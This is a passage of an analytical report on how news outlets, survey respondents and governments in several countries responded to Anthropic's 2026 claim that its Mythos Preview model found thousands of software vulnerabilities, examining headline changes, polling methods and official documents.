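### The New York Times and NPR

Roose's report is the most sceptical of the articles from the first two days. Roose interviewed Kaplan and Logan Graham, put "thousands" in quotation marks and attributed it to Anthropic. Roose also reported that Anthropic's projected annual revenue had more than tripled, and that OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too risky but released it later. The GPT-2 example is useful context because it shows that a company can withhold a model over dangers that don't turn out as feared.

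Roose then advised taking companies' claims about unreleased models "with a grain of salt", but added that in this case researchers with access had called the model a significant risk. The only researcher he quoted in support was Elia Zaitsev of CrowdStrike. Roose disclosed that CrowdStrike was a Project Glasswing partner and that Zaitsev's statement accompanied Anthropic's announcement. He also quoted the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks on the dangers of AI agents, but did not disclose that this company was a partner too.

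The New York Times quoted Zaitsev as saying "What once took months now happens in minutes with A.I.", which readers will probably take to mean finding flaws. The Guardian's fuller quotation shows that he meant the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attacker's use of it. Neither quotation is about how many vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found.

NPR published a different kind of article four days later. It quoted Anthropic's claim but started the quotation just after the words "thousands of", leaving out the figure. That may have been caution or just a convenient place to cut. The omission kept the least certain part of the claim out of the article, but it also left readers with no idea of the scale.

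The NPR article's sources make up for much of this. Daniel Blackford of the security firm Proofpoint told NPR that ordinary computer users had no particular reason to worry. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, argued that finding a flaw is only the first step towards an attack. He also gave the article its national angle, arguing that keeping Mythos private gave the United States time before freely available models, mostly Chinese, caught up. NPR disclosed that a fourth source, Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation, belonged to Project Glasswing, but did not mention that Anthropic had just donated $2.5 million to open-source security groups through the foundation.

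The most useful source was Daniel Stenberg of curl, who was not in the project. He estimated that about one in ten of the reports his team was receiving in 2026 described a security vulnerability, and that most of the rest described real but ordinary bugs. Those reports were made with earlier AI models. His estimate is close to the 11% that curl's maintainers accepted from Anthropic's scanning service in November. NPR's readers in April were therefore better able to interpret a large count of AI-found "vulnerabilities" than readers of any news report that printed the count.

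Timing may explain more of these differences than the choice of outlet. None of the articles from 7 and 8 April quotes an independent expert, while the later ones from NPR (11 April) and Fortune (13 April) both do. On 13 April David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that companies already have "a pile" of known flaws that they don't fix. The Guardian's coverage also changed within a week. On 14 April, in *AI Companies Make Powerful Tech* (2026), its own contributors warned readers not to get carried away by the hype. Selecting only each outlet's first report favours agency copy and misses this later coverage.

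### One analysis under three headlines

Reuters' sceptical analysis of 20 May also ran in several countries. The three outlets below all printed the same first sentence, in which fears that Mythos could turbocharge hacking "are looking overstated", but their headlines differ in strength.

| Country | Outlet | Wording of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The Star | "overstated" |
| Australia | iTnews | "likely 'overstated'" |
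| South Africa | TechCentral | "overblown", to judge by the article's web address |

The Star's version, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), still has the agency's "Analysis-" label in front, so the newspaper probably printed the headline as it arrived. iTnews' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model likely 'overstated'* adds "likely", which restores some of the article's caution. Its quotation marks suggest that someone in the story said "overstated", but none of the people quoted did, and the judgment was the reporter's.

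"Overblown" comes from the text, where some people in cybersecurity use it to describe the broader response to Mythos. The headline applies the word to the fears themselves, which turns one group's opinion of how governments behaved into a finding about the danger.

TechCentral also shortened the article. It cut Anthropic's comment, a passage on talks between the White House and AI companies, and the remarks of the former FBI official Cynthia Kaiser, which are some of the best support for the headline. It replaced Reuters' subheading about practitioners seeing "measured risk" with "Looming crisis?". It also placed a link between the paragraphs to its own story, *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert*, so a South African reader could read that the fears were overblown and, a few lines later, that the country's banks were acting on them.

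That link is the clearest national angle in any of the republished articles, and TechCentral added it without changing a word of what Reuters wrote about the model. Content analysts who code only an article's text would miss it.

### Criticism in translation

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender's essay against the summer's AI hype also spread abroad, but more slowly than the agency reports. A Japanese translation appeared after two days, a Turkish one after six, and a summary in Ukraine. AFP's report on Mythos had reached Canada on the day of the announcement and Ireland and Malaysia the next day, because agencies send their copy straight to newsrooms and the outlets in those countries needed no translation.

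A translator has a chance to read the text closely but is not obliged to check its facts. For example, a translator would have had no particular reason to look up the essay's date for the Mythos claim, which was wrong. An essay also carries its authors' names and opinions, so readers in Tokyo or Istanbul could at least tell whose judgment they were getting, while readers of AFP's sentence about thousands of vulnerabilities could not.

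In both cases the reporting and the argument came from elsewhere. Japanese readers of the essay got two critics in the United States assessing American companies. That may be good information, but it isn't a Japanese view of Mythos. Counting the translation as Japanese scepticism would be the same mistake as counting AFP's text as British credulity.

### How far a small sample can go

The first-week reports and the second Fortune article amount to six separate texts: one each from Reuters, AFP, The New York Times and NPR, and two from Fortune. None mentions the 198 reviews. If these six were a random sample, which they are not, a share of reports mentioning the 198 as high as 39% would still be compatible with finding none, since

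(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

So the omission was common, but nobody can tell from six texts whether it was nearly universal.

The evidence on national differences is even weaker. Four of the six texts come from American outlets and two from international agencies. None of the first-week articles here was written by a British, Indian or Chinese outlet's own reporters, so there is nothing to compare with the American ones. Reuters attributed the claim and AFP didn't, which is why the table seems to show that American outlets attributed it and British and Indian ones didn't.

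Filling all eighteen places would not be enough to support a claim about national habits. With one newspaper per country, any difference between Britain and Germany could equally be a difference between The Guardian and the German paper chosen. Such a claim would need at least several newspapers of each kind in each country, with agency copy counted separately.

Republished stories allow one cleaner comparison, because the event, the reporter and the sources are the same in every version. Any differences come from the outlets' editors or from the agency's own updates. A researcher could collect hundreds of copies of one agency report and record how each outlet changed the headline, the attribution and the final paragraphs. The three headlines from May are too few for that, and they come from different kinds of outlet, since iTnews and TechCentral are technology sites and The Star is a general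 newspaper. But they show that readers' first impressions of the same 20 May analysis could range from "likely" to "overblown" before they read anything Reuters wrote.

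## What the public comes to believe

More than 100,000 people have answered large surveys about AI since the start of 2025. Most of the questions are about how AI makes people feel or what it will do to jobs, and few are about a particular claim, such as Anthropic's claim about thousands of vulnerabilities. The answers are therefore better evidence of the opinions readers bring to a capability claim than of what they conclude from it.

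### Ability, expectation and worry

A statement like "Americans fear AI" can mix up three different things: what people think AI can do now, what they expect it to do later, and how worried they are. One person may think little of today's chatbots and still expect AI to cause mass unemployment, while another may rate them highly and not worry. Researchers also blur such distinctions. Biały and colleagues found that studies often use "perception", "attitude" and "opinion" interchangeably, although perception concerns how people understand AI and attitude concerns whether they approve of it.

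Two American surveys provide an example of each belief. The polling company YouGov conducted the first online, and Anthropic (2026) published it. The second is from the non-partisan Pew Research Center (2026).

| Belief | Question | Survey | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability now | How well AI could do each of 14 work tasks today | Anthropic, November–December 2025, 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | As good as or better than humans: 75% for research, 44% for service and support |
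| Expectation | Whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the US over 20 years | Pew, 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 US adults | Fewer 71%, more 5% |
| Worry | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned or more excited | Pew, same survey | More concerned 52%, more excited 9%, equally both 37% |

People can believe that AI is capable and still not want it in their work. Nearly half of Americans told Anthropic they wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even for research and data analysis, the tasks on which Americans rated AI highest.

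The share of people counted as worried also depends on where the pollster sets the threshold. Anthropic listed 20 possible harms and counted people as worried if they chose at least "somewhat worried", the second point on a five-point scale. With that low threshold, 64% were worried about losing jobs to AI, but for 17 of the 20 harms a majority was not worried.

Pollsters can also leave out a middle option. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a May 2026 Elon University poll, asked people whether AI would undermine people's sense of purpose or help them find more, and they chose the first by 64% to 36%. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and more than a third did, so some of Elon's 64% might have chosen a similar option if they had been offered one. Most people in the Elon poll also reported good experiences with AI, such as learning new things, while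 69% expected it to weaken human bonds. Reporting only one of these answers would be misleading.

### Concern since ChatGPT

Pew has asked Americans almost every year whether they are more concerned than excited about AI. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38% in December 2022. It reached 52% by August 2023 and has since stayed between 50% and 52%.

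Summarising the series in August 2026, Pew Research Center wrote that Americans had become increasingly worried about AI over the years. Worry did rise over the full five years, but nearly all of the increase came in the eight months after December 2022, just after ChatGPT launched. Concern among young adults has kept rising, but they are only about a fifth of the adult population, so even a ten-point rise among them would move the national figure by about two points.

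Concern stayed flat while Americans heard much more about AI and models improved enormously. In 2025, 47% of Americans had heard "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics. The Mythos announcement fell between Pew's two latest polls, in which concern went from 50% to 52%, a change small enough to be sampling error. Even if the announcement did alarm people, a question this broad would probably not detect it.

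Expectations moved more than worry did. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

News could explain the jump in 2023 more plausibly than any other part of the series. Coverage of AI had multiplied, and the open letter calling for a pause in training appeared that March. But millions of people tried ChatGPT in the same months, and Pew's figures can't show whether their worry came from the news or from using the chatbot.

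### Opinion in other countries

The polling company Ipsos asks people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence" make them nervous, and separately whether they make them excited. Its 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, on average, 52% were excited and 53% nervous, so at least 5% must have agreed with both statements. These figures aren't comparable with Pew's 52%, because Pew asked people which feeling was stronger.

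North Americans and Europeans generally report low excitement and high nervousness about AI. In Britain, 62% were nervous and only 29% excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, which covers a 32-country survey round. China and Indonesia had the highest excitement in 2025, with fewer than half of people nervous. The countries surveyed change from round to round, so a small change in the average may only reflect which countries were included.

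Countries also rank differently depending on the question. The table combines a 2025 Ipsos question about trust with a 2026 Ipsos and Google question about whether advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI matters more than protecting affected industries through regulation. Both sets of figures appear in the AI Index.

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, 2025 | Put advances through AI ahead of protecting industries, 2026 |
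|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 53% |
| Japan | 32% | 67% |
| Britain | 39% | 54% |
| Canada | 40% | 52% |
| Germany | 49% | 63% |
| India | 65% | 46% |
| Singapore | 81% | 53% |

Japanese people trust their government about as little as Americans do, but are much keener to put innovation first. Indians trust their government more than Japanese people do, but are less keen to put innovation first.

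Even the share of Americans who trust their government to regulate AI depends on the poll. Pew found in spring 2025 that 44% trusted it to regulate AI *effectively*. Ipsos asked about *responsible* regulation and found 31%. A journalist could correctly report that nearly half of Americans trust their government on AI, or that under a third do.

### Anthropic's poll of the public and its staff

In August 2026 Anthropic asked American adults and its own employees mostly the same questions. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, as well as a skilled professional. Anthropic asked them to judge only what would be technically possible, regardless of whether any company would use AI for it.

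*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the staff who responded and US adults largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. On average, the staff also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while Americans with jobs expected 28%.

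If the news had left people badly misinformed about today's AI, there would probably be a gap on the first question too. The agreement suggests that the public has a fair idea of what AI can do now, at least on familiar tasks, and that the disagreement is about speed. But both groups could still be wrong. Familiar tasks are also the easiest to judge, since anyone can ask a chatbot for an email and read the result, while very few people can judge a claim about flaws in an operating system.

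Anthropic's employees had reasons to expect more. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the employees. Some employees presumably know about models that Anthropic has not released. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job at an AI company, and those who work there have a financial interest in being right.

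In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the groups to different beliefs about AI's abilities rather than different theories of the economy.

### How far to trust the company's figures

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, describes how Anthropic collected the answers. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from 11 to 23 August through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. The panel excludes people who don't use the internet. The staff figures come from an unweighted internal poll of 1,334 employees across all departments.

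The 39% also depends on what Anthropic did with people who had no opinion. Between 12% and 21% of the American adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and Anthropic left them out of the percentages. Park doesn't give the share for the Nobel question, but if it lay within that range, the proportion of *all* adults asked who expected such a discovery was between

0.39 × 0.79 ≈ 31% and 0.39 × 0.88 ≈ 34%

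Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Anthropic also asked half the adults about 2027 instead of 2030, so the 39% comes from at most about 5,500 people.

Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults from 17 to 24 September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose five points to 44%, the largest change on any item. Chance alone would seldom produce a change that big in samples this large. In the weeks between the polls, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and newspapers began covering the argument over AI's mathematical results, so news may have raised expectations. But different people answered the second poll, and the makeup of such panels can change in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

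Sacher and colleagues also fed the answers into Anthropic's own economic model, which produced 2030 growth rates for the American economy of 5.4% from the median adult's answers and 17.1% from the median employee's. The model calculated these rates, so a headline such as "Americans expect 5.4% growth" would attribute to the public a forecast it did not make.

Anthropic has an interest in people believing that AI will soon be very powerful, and it chose the questions and the comparison group. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the company has also published unwelcome results. For example, it found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in its survey.

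Experts who don't work for Anthropic provide a better check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and members of the public for forecasts, and the AI Index compares the two. When the groups disagreed about AI's abilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. So the general direction of Anthropic's result is not limited to its staff.

One forecast of faster AI progress already looks more accurate than the slower one. The experts predicted a 2030 score on the FrontierMath benchmark 25 percentage points higher than the public did, so the public can't have predicted more than 75%. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026. The public gave AI a higher chance than the experts did of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2030. In November 2026, as Gary Marcus reported, Levent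 Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, with Claude's help. A single success could be luck, and the public may simply know less about how hard those problems are.

Comparisons of expert and public opinion can easily go wrong. The AI Index reports in the highlights of its public opinion chapter that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of American work hours in 2030, while the public expects 10%. Later in the chapter, the experts' median is 18%, which is 8.2 points above the public's. The 80% is almost certainly a slip for 18%, and a reporter who relied on the highlights would describe a gap of 70 points instead of about eight.

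### Do gloomy newspapers make worried countries?

North American newspapers are more negative about AI than those in India, China or the Gulf, and North Americans are among the more nervous respondents in Ipsos' surveys. This is weak evidence that the newspapers made them nervous, because these countries differ in many other ways that could also affect how people feel about AI.

Attitudes toward AI may also reflect trust in government and economic outlook. Biały and colleagues report that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI itself. People who expect their government to control a technology properly have less reason to fear it, and Americans trust their government on AI less than people in any other country Ipsos surveyed. Ipsos also found that excitement about AI seemed tied to economic outlook, so apparent opinions about AI may partly reflect optimism about the country's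 future.

Experience of AI also differs between countries. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. Anthropic found that 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. It is unclear whether using AI reduces worry, because people who don't worry about AI may be the first to adopt it.

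The role of income is harder to determine because the measures conflict. The Melbourne survey found more use of AI at work in poorer countries, but its online samples there overrepresented educated city dwellers. Data covering whole populations show more AI use in richer countries. A researcher adjusting for income and AI use would first have to decide which figures to trust.

Readers can also influence what newspapers publish. Editors watch what people read, and some of the British journalists the Reuters Institute interviewed had traffic targets. If worried readers click on worrying stories, newspapers may publish more of them.

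India is a useful counterexample. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI there rose by 14 percentage points, the sharpest rise of any country Ipsos surveyed, while excitement rose by only two. Yet Piper and Pearman had found the Indian press favourable to AI up to September 2024, though they studied only English-language outlets and coverage may have changed after that. Still, anyone who attributes American worry to American newspapers should also be able to explain the rise in India.

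The comparison also covers only four regions, so a trait that has nothing to do with AI, such as rainfall, has an even chance of putting North America at one end of the ranking. Adding more countries would help, but rich countries also tend to resemble one another in other ways. Researchers would learn more by following the same people over time and recording what they read and how their opinions changed, or by comparing people in one country whose local newspapers cover AI differently.

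### Experiments with headlines

An experiment avoids most of these problems because the researcher randomly assigns what people read, so the groups differ only by chance in trust, income and experience of AI. Experiments are uncommon in this field. Of the 251 studies of public attitudes that Biały and colleagues reviewed, about 31 were survey experiments, and these covered all kinds of questions about AI.

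*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks into steps the common complaint that stories about AI wiping out humanity distract people from the harm it does now. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draws attention away from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence, and other causes are possible. For example, ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the talk of extinction.

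The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about catastrophic AI risk distracts individual readers from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about different risks.

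In Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which remained their greater worry. This suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

This experiment is the best evidence that a few headlines about AI can change what people think of it, and because the headlines were assigned at random, the change can be attributed to them. It is weaker evidence about public debate. Agenda-setting changes which problems people want the government to deal with first, and a reader equally concerned about two problems can still want one dealt with before the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result also does not show whether talk of extinction diverts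 research funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Officials could neglect present harms even if the public worried about them as much as before.

Experiments of this kind usually collect answers minutes after people have read the text, and opinions that change quickly often change back. Alan Gerber and colleagues found in 2011 that television advertisements in a Texas governor's race strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect faded within days. The effects of news about AI might last longer, since the news is repeated for weeks, or be weaker, since people outside an experiment can scroll past it and will often see a contrary story.

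### The effect of giving a figure's basis

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people interpret a capability figure differently when they are told what it is based on. Such an experiment would show whether coverage that repeats unchecked figures misleads readers, and it would not be difficult to run. One group could read that, according to Anthropic, its model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities. A second could read the same sentence and learn that people had checked 198 of the model's reports. A third could read all of this and an independent expert's assessment.

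Afterwards, all three groups would estimate how many of the flaws a person had confirmed, and say how much they trusted the claim and how worried they were. These questions should be separate because the extra sentence could affect each answer differently. Readers who learn about the 198 reviews may lower their estimate but trust Anthropic more for being open about it. Or they may find any mention of checking reassuring and believe the full figure more firmly, in which case reporters would have to explain the basis for the figure as well as state it.

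In Anthropic's survey, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, nearly three times the share that trusted AI companies. The question was about decisions, not the truth of announcements, but this is a reason to expect that an outside assessment would change more minds than a company's own caveat.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, when about half of each group agrees with a statement, a researcher needs

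2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people per group

Three groups would require about 4,700 people, less than half the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Asking the same people again a week later would show whether the effect lasted, but the researcher would need to recruit more people at the start because some would not come back.

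## How governments respond to reported claims

Within three weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, officials in at least five countries met bankers about AI and cyberattacks. Americans' concern about AI barely changed after the announcement, so the officials can hardly have been responding to public pressure. They must have learned of the claim, and judged it, in some other way.

### Three routes to an official

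Officials can learn of a capability claim from the news, a private company briefing, or a state evaluator (a public body that tests the model itself), and the source affects what they know. A minister who read AFP's report in April saw "thousands of vulnerabilities" stated as fact. A minister briefed by Anthropic could ask questions, but only of the company that makes the model. A minister who relied on the UK AI Security Institute had independent results on simulated attacks, but they did not confirm the number of vulnerabilities.

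Dates are the simplest evidence of how an official learned of a claim, because an official who acted before a story appeared can't have been reacting to it. Official documents often contain footnotes, or wording such as "claimed", that point to a source. Officials also sometimes mention in speeches and press conferences how they heard about a claim.

This evidence is limited because a minister might read an alarming headline, ask the evaluators about it, and later cite only their test, even though the news prompted the action. The routes can also overlap. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that Anthropic gave the institute early access to Mythos Preview, so even the independent test depended on the company's cooperation.

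### April: ministers, central banks and bankers

The American meeting came first, on 7 April, the day of the announcement, when Bessent and Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Coverage of the announcement can hardly have caused a meeting on the same day. A private briefing more likely prompted it, since Anthropic had already been discussing the model with the government, although Fortune's story in March could also have alerted officials. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett described the meeting less dramatically than the headlines did. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports his explanation that the bankers were in town for other meetings and Bessent brought them over.

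The news seems to have mattered more in London. On 14 April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told a New York audience that people had woken up on, he thought, "last Friday" to learn that Anthropic might have cracked open the world of cyber risk (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). That Friday was 10 April, three days after the announcement but only one day after Reuters' sources described the Washington meeting, so Bailey may have noticed the American government's reaction before the company's claim. But the remark was casual, and Bailey could equally have heard the news from a colleague.

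The Bank then planned to discuss Mythos at its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, where British authorities and financial firms prepare for disruption, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee had already asked for more work on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, in payments and financial markets.

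The European Central Bank responded more quietly. Its supervisors planned to raise Anthropic's Mythos model in their regular conversations with banks and had not scheduled a special meeting with top managers, according to the single source behind Reuters' *ECB to warn banks about risks from Anthropic AI's new model* (2026). On 16 April, The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reported that German banks had discussed the model with the regulator BaFin and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Five days later, Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel said the model "appears capable" of quickly finding and exploiting flaws in financial institutions' software, according to Reuters' *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic’s Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns* (2026).

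India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the threat from "the latest AI Model" unprecedented at a meeting with banks. News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) includes no company name or figure. On 24 April Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the governor of the central bank and the heads of the country's three largest banks. In the transcript published by the Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she based her concern on recent discussions at the G7, the G20 and the International Monetary Fund, saying the threat was "already upon us".

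By then, officials were getting claims from one another. This makes a claim harder to trace, because several ministers who give the same warning may all have heard it from one colleague. If so, their agreement adds little evidence.

Katayama also proposed a working group that one might call "a Japanese version of Project Glasswing". Its members include the Japanese operations of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the American government was to contribute, according to Okasaka's *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*. The Financial Services Agency will not disclose the group's discussions (*Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026)). Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, asked Anthropic to brief the board's members, and the company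 agreed (CMS's *AI and cyber risk* (2026)). Officials who had already heard of the claim thus brought in the company to explain it. Outsiders can't check which figures or caveats Anthropic gave them.

### The White House and rules on releasing models

In the last week of April, the White House's cyber office held one meeting with technology and security companies and another with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models before federal, state and local governments use them. One of its two sources said officials had been working on the plan before Mythos. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that officials had also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order, so the companies knew about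 the proposed rules before newspaper readers did.

Some reporting at this point would have misled any official who relied on it. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) presented Mythos as able to find flaws "in almost all websites". Anthropic had instead claimed flaws in every major operating system and web browser, the programs people use to visit websites.

On 6 May Hassett said that the administration was studying an order that would require companies to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the draft instead let developers choose whether to give the government access before release, for up to 90 days. Days before the planned signing, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than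 60 like-minded figures had asked for compulsory tests.

The White House called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning to say the industry worried that voluntary review could turn into licensing. An unnamed official said the call "derailed" the order. Trump said the signing was called off because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

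Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the order cut the 90 days to 30 after some in the industry had pushed for 14. This is fairly direct evidence that industry shaped the text. Nothing in these accounts links the changes to news coverage, although coverage may have helped put pre-release testing on the agenda.

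*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, contains no company or model names and no count of vulnerabilities. It rules out compulsory licensing under its section on releasing models. It also creates a clearinghouse to validate vulnerabilities, work that Anthropic had hired outside firms to do, and directs the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Officials may share the results with developers and researchers, but journalists will probably keep relying on the figures that companies publish.

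### What official documents repeated

British ministers relied on a government test. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders that the AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model it had assessed. They gave no count of vulnerabilities. Six days later, Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, wrote to operators of essential services on behalf of Ofcom, the communications regulator. Black cited the same evaluation but called the model "incrementally more capable", so government findings, too, can evidently change when they are repeated.

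On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury jointly warned that frontier models' cyber abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". The sentence does not identify the models, the tasks or who made the measurements. A newspaper that published it without giving a basis for the claim would be repeating it unchecked.

Other documents mention the model without a number. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Court of Directors* (2026) record that the Bank's board discussed Mythos on 23 April as a model that could identify unknown vulnerabilities. The Australian regulator APRA (2026) named Mythos in an April letter based mostly on a late-2025 review of large banks, insurers and pension funds. The letter criticised company boards for "overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries". Officials are prone to the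 same fault when an AI company briefs them.

The clearest use of Anthropic's own count came in July, in a letter to Dame Meg Hillier, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee. In a footnote to *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) wrote that Anthropic "claimed to have identified 23,019 candidate software vulnerabilities". The footnote was more careful than much of the press coverage because it attributed and dated the figure and kept the word "candidate". In the main text, however, Bailey treated the findings as "large numbers of weaknesses in existing software". By the date of the figure, reviewers had judged only 1,726 of the candidates valid, though that is also a large number.

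*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, cited Anthropic's technical post, the AI Security Institute's tests and a Reuters story about the European Central Bank's plan to question bankers. The Bank for International Settlements serves central banks, yet its economists cited a press report for what a central bank was planning, and that report's headline credited one source.

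They also reported that the public catalogue of known flaws gained almost 20 critical entries a day between 1 April and 18 May, compared with 10 a day in 2022–25. They suggested that Mythos and other models might be responsible, but warned that the software industry's growth also affects the count. The increase amounts to about 480 extra entries over the 48 days. Anthropic had announced only 88 published notices, of all severities, so its own scan of open-source software can account for less than a fifth of the rise. Partners' repairs to their own products may account for more.

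The table summarises what these documents cite.

| Date, 2026 | Document | Company's count | Press report | Government test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Letter by Kendall and Jarvis | No | No | Yes, of Mythos |
| 21 April | Letter by Black, Ofcom | No | No | Yes, of Mythos |
| 23 April | Bank of England board minutes | No | No | No |
| 24 April | Katayama's press conference | No | No | No |
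| April | APRA's letter | No | No | No |
| 15 May | British joint statement | No | No | None named |
| 2 June | US executive order | No | No | No, but orders new ones |
| 9 July | Bailey's letter | Yes, 23,019 candidates | No | Yes, of GPT-5.5 |
| July | Aldasoro and colleagues | No | Yes, Reuters | Yes, of both models |

Only one of the nine official texts includes Anthropic's count, the "thousands" that filled the April headlines. This is weak evidence about what officials believed, because these are only the texts they published, and officials choose sources they can defend in public.

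### Acting before anyone has checked

Isaac Evans told Reuters in May that what people knew about the model's effect in the field did not justify government responses like these. He saw a "really big communication gap" between practitioners and policymakers over them. In the same article, Vicens added that the rush to respond had amplified both the perceived threat and Anthropic's stature.

Governments have good reason to act before the claims are verified, because checking thousands of secret flaws takes months and attackers won't wait. Even David Lindner, who doubted that Mythos changed much, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China would have a version within five or six months. Bailey conceded in July that success in simulated attacks didn't prove that models could reliably break into well-defended systems, but argued that nobody could assume such limits would last. Bailey also warned that if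 AI tools report far more flaws, banks must install far more updates, and hurried updates can cause outages even without an attack.

Frazier and Rozenshtein also argue that if a government has no orderly process in place when a serious AI-enabled attack happens, it will write rules in a panic, and those rules are likely to be worse. They acknowledge that such a process has drawbacks, including delayed releases and the chance for officials to favour certain companies when they help choose who gets early access.

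The evidence a government needs should therefore depend on what it proposes to do. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to update software, keep backups and discuss security at board level, which they described as the usual precautions against ordinary attacks. That advice would have been sound even if Mythos had found nothing. The joint statement of 15 May introduced no new requirements either. Holding a model back for 90 days is more burdensome, so it needs better evidence, and compulsory testing of every new model needs better evidence still.

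Claims that institutions are prepared also need evidence. In April the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance said in a statement that the financial industry "is prepared for these developments" (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 20 May Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told MPs more cautiously that the biggest banks "should be well placed". When the MP John Grady pointed out the difference between "should be" and "are", Breeden called that "a reasonable point to make" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

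### When news moves political agendas

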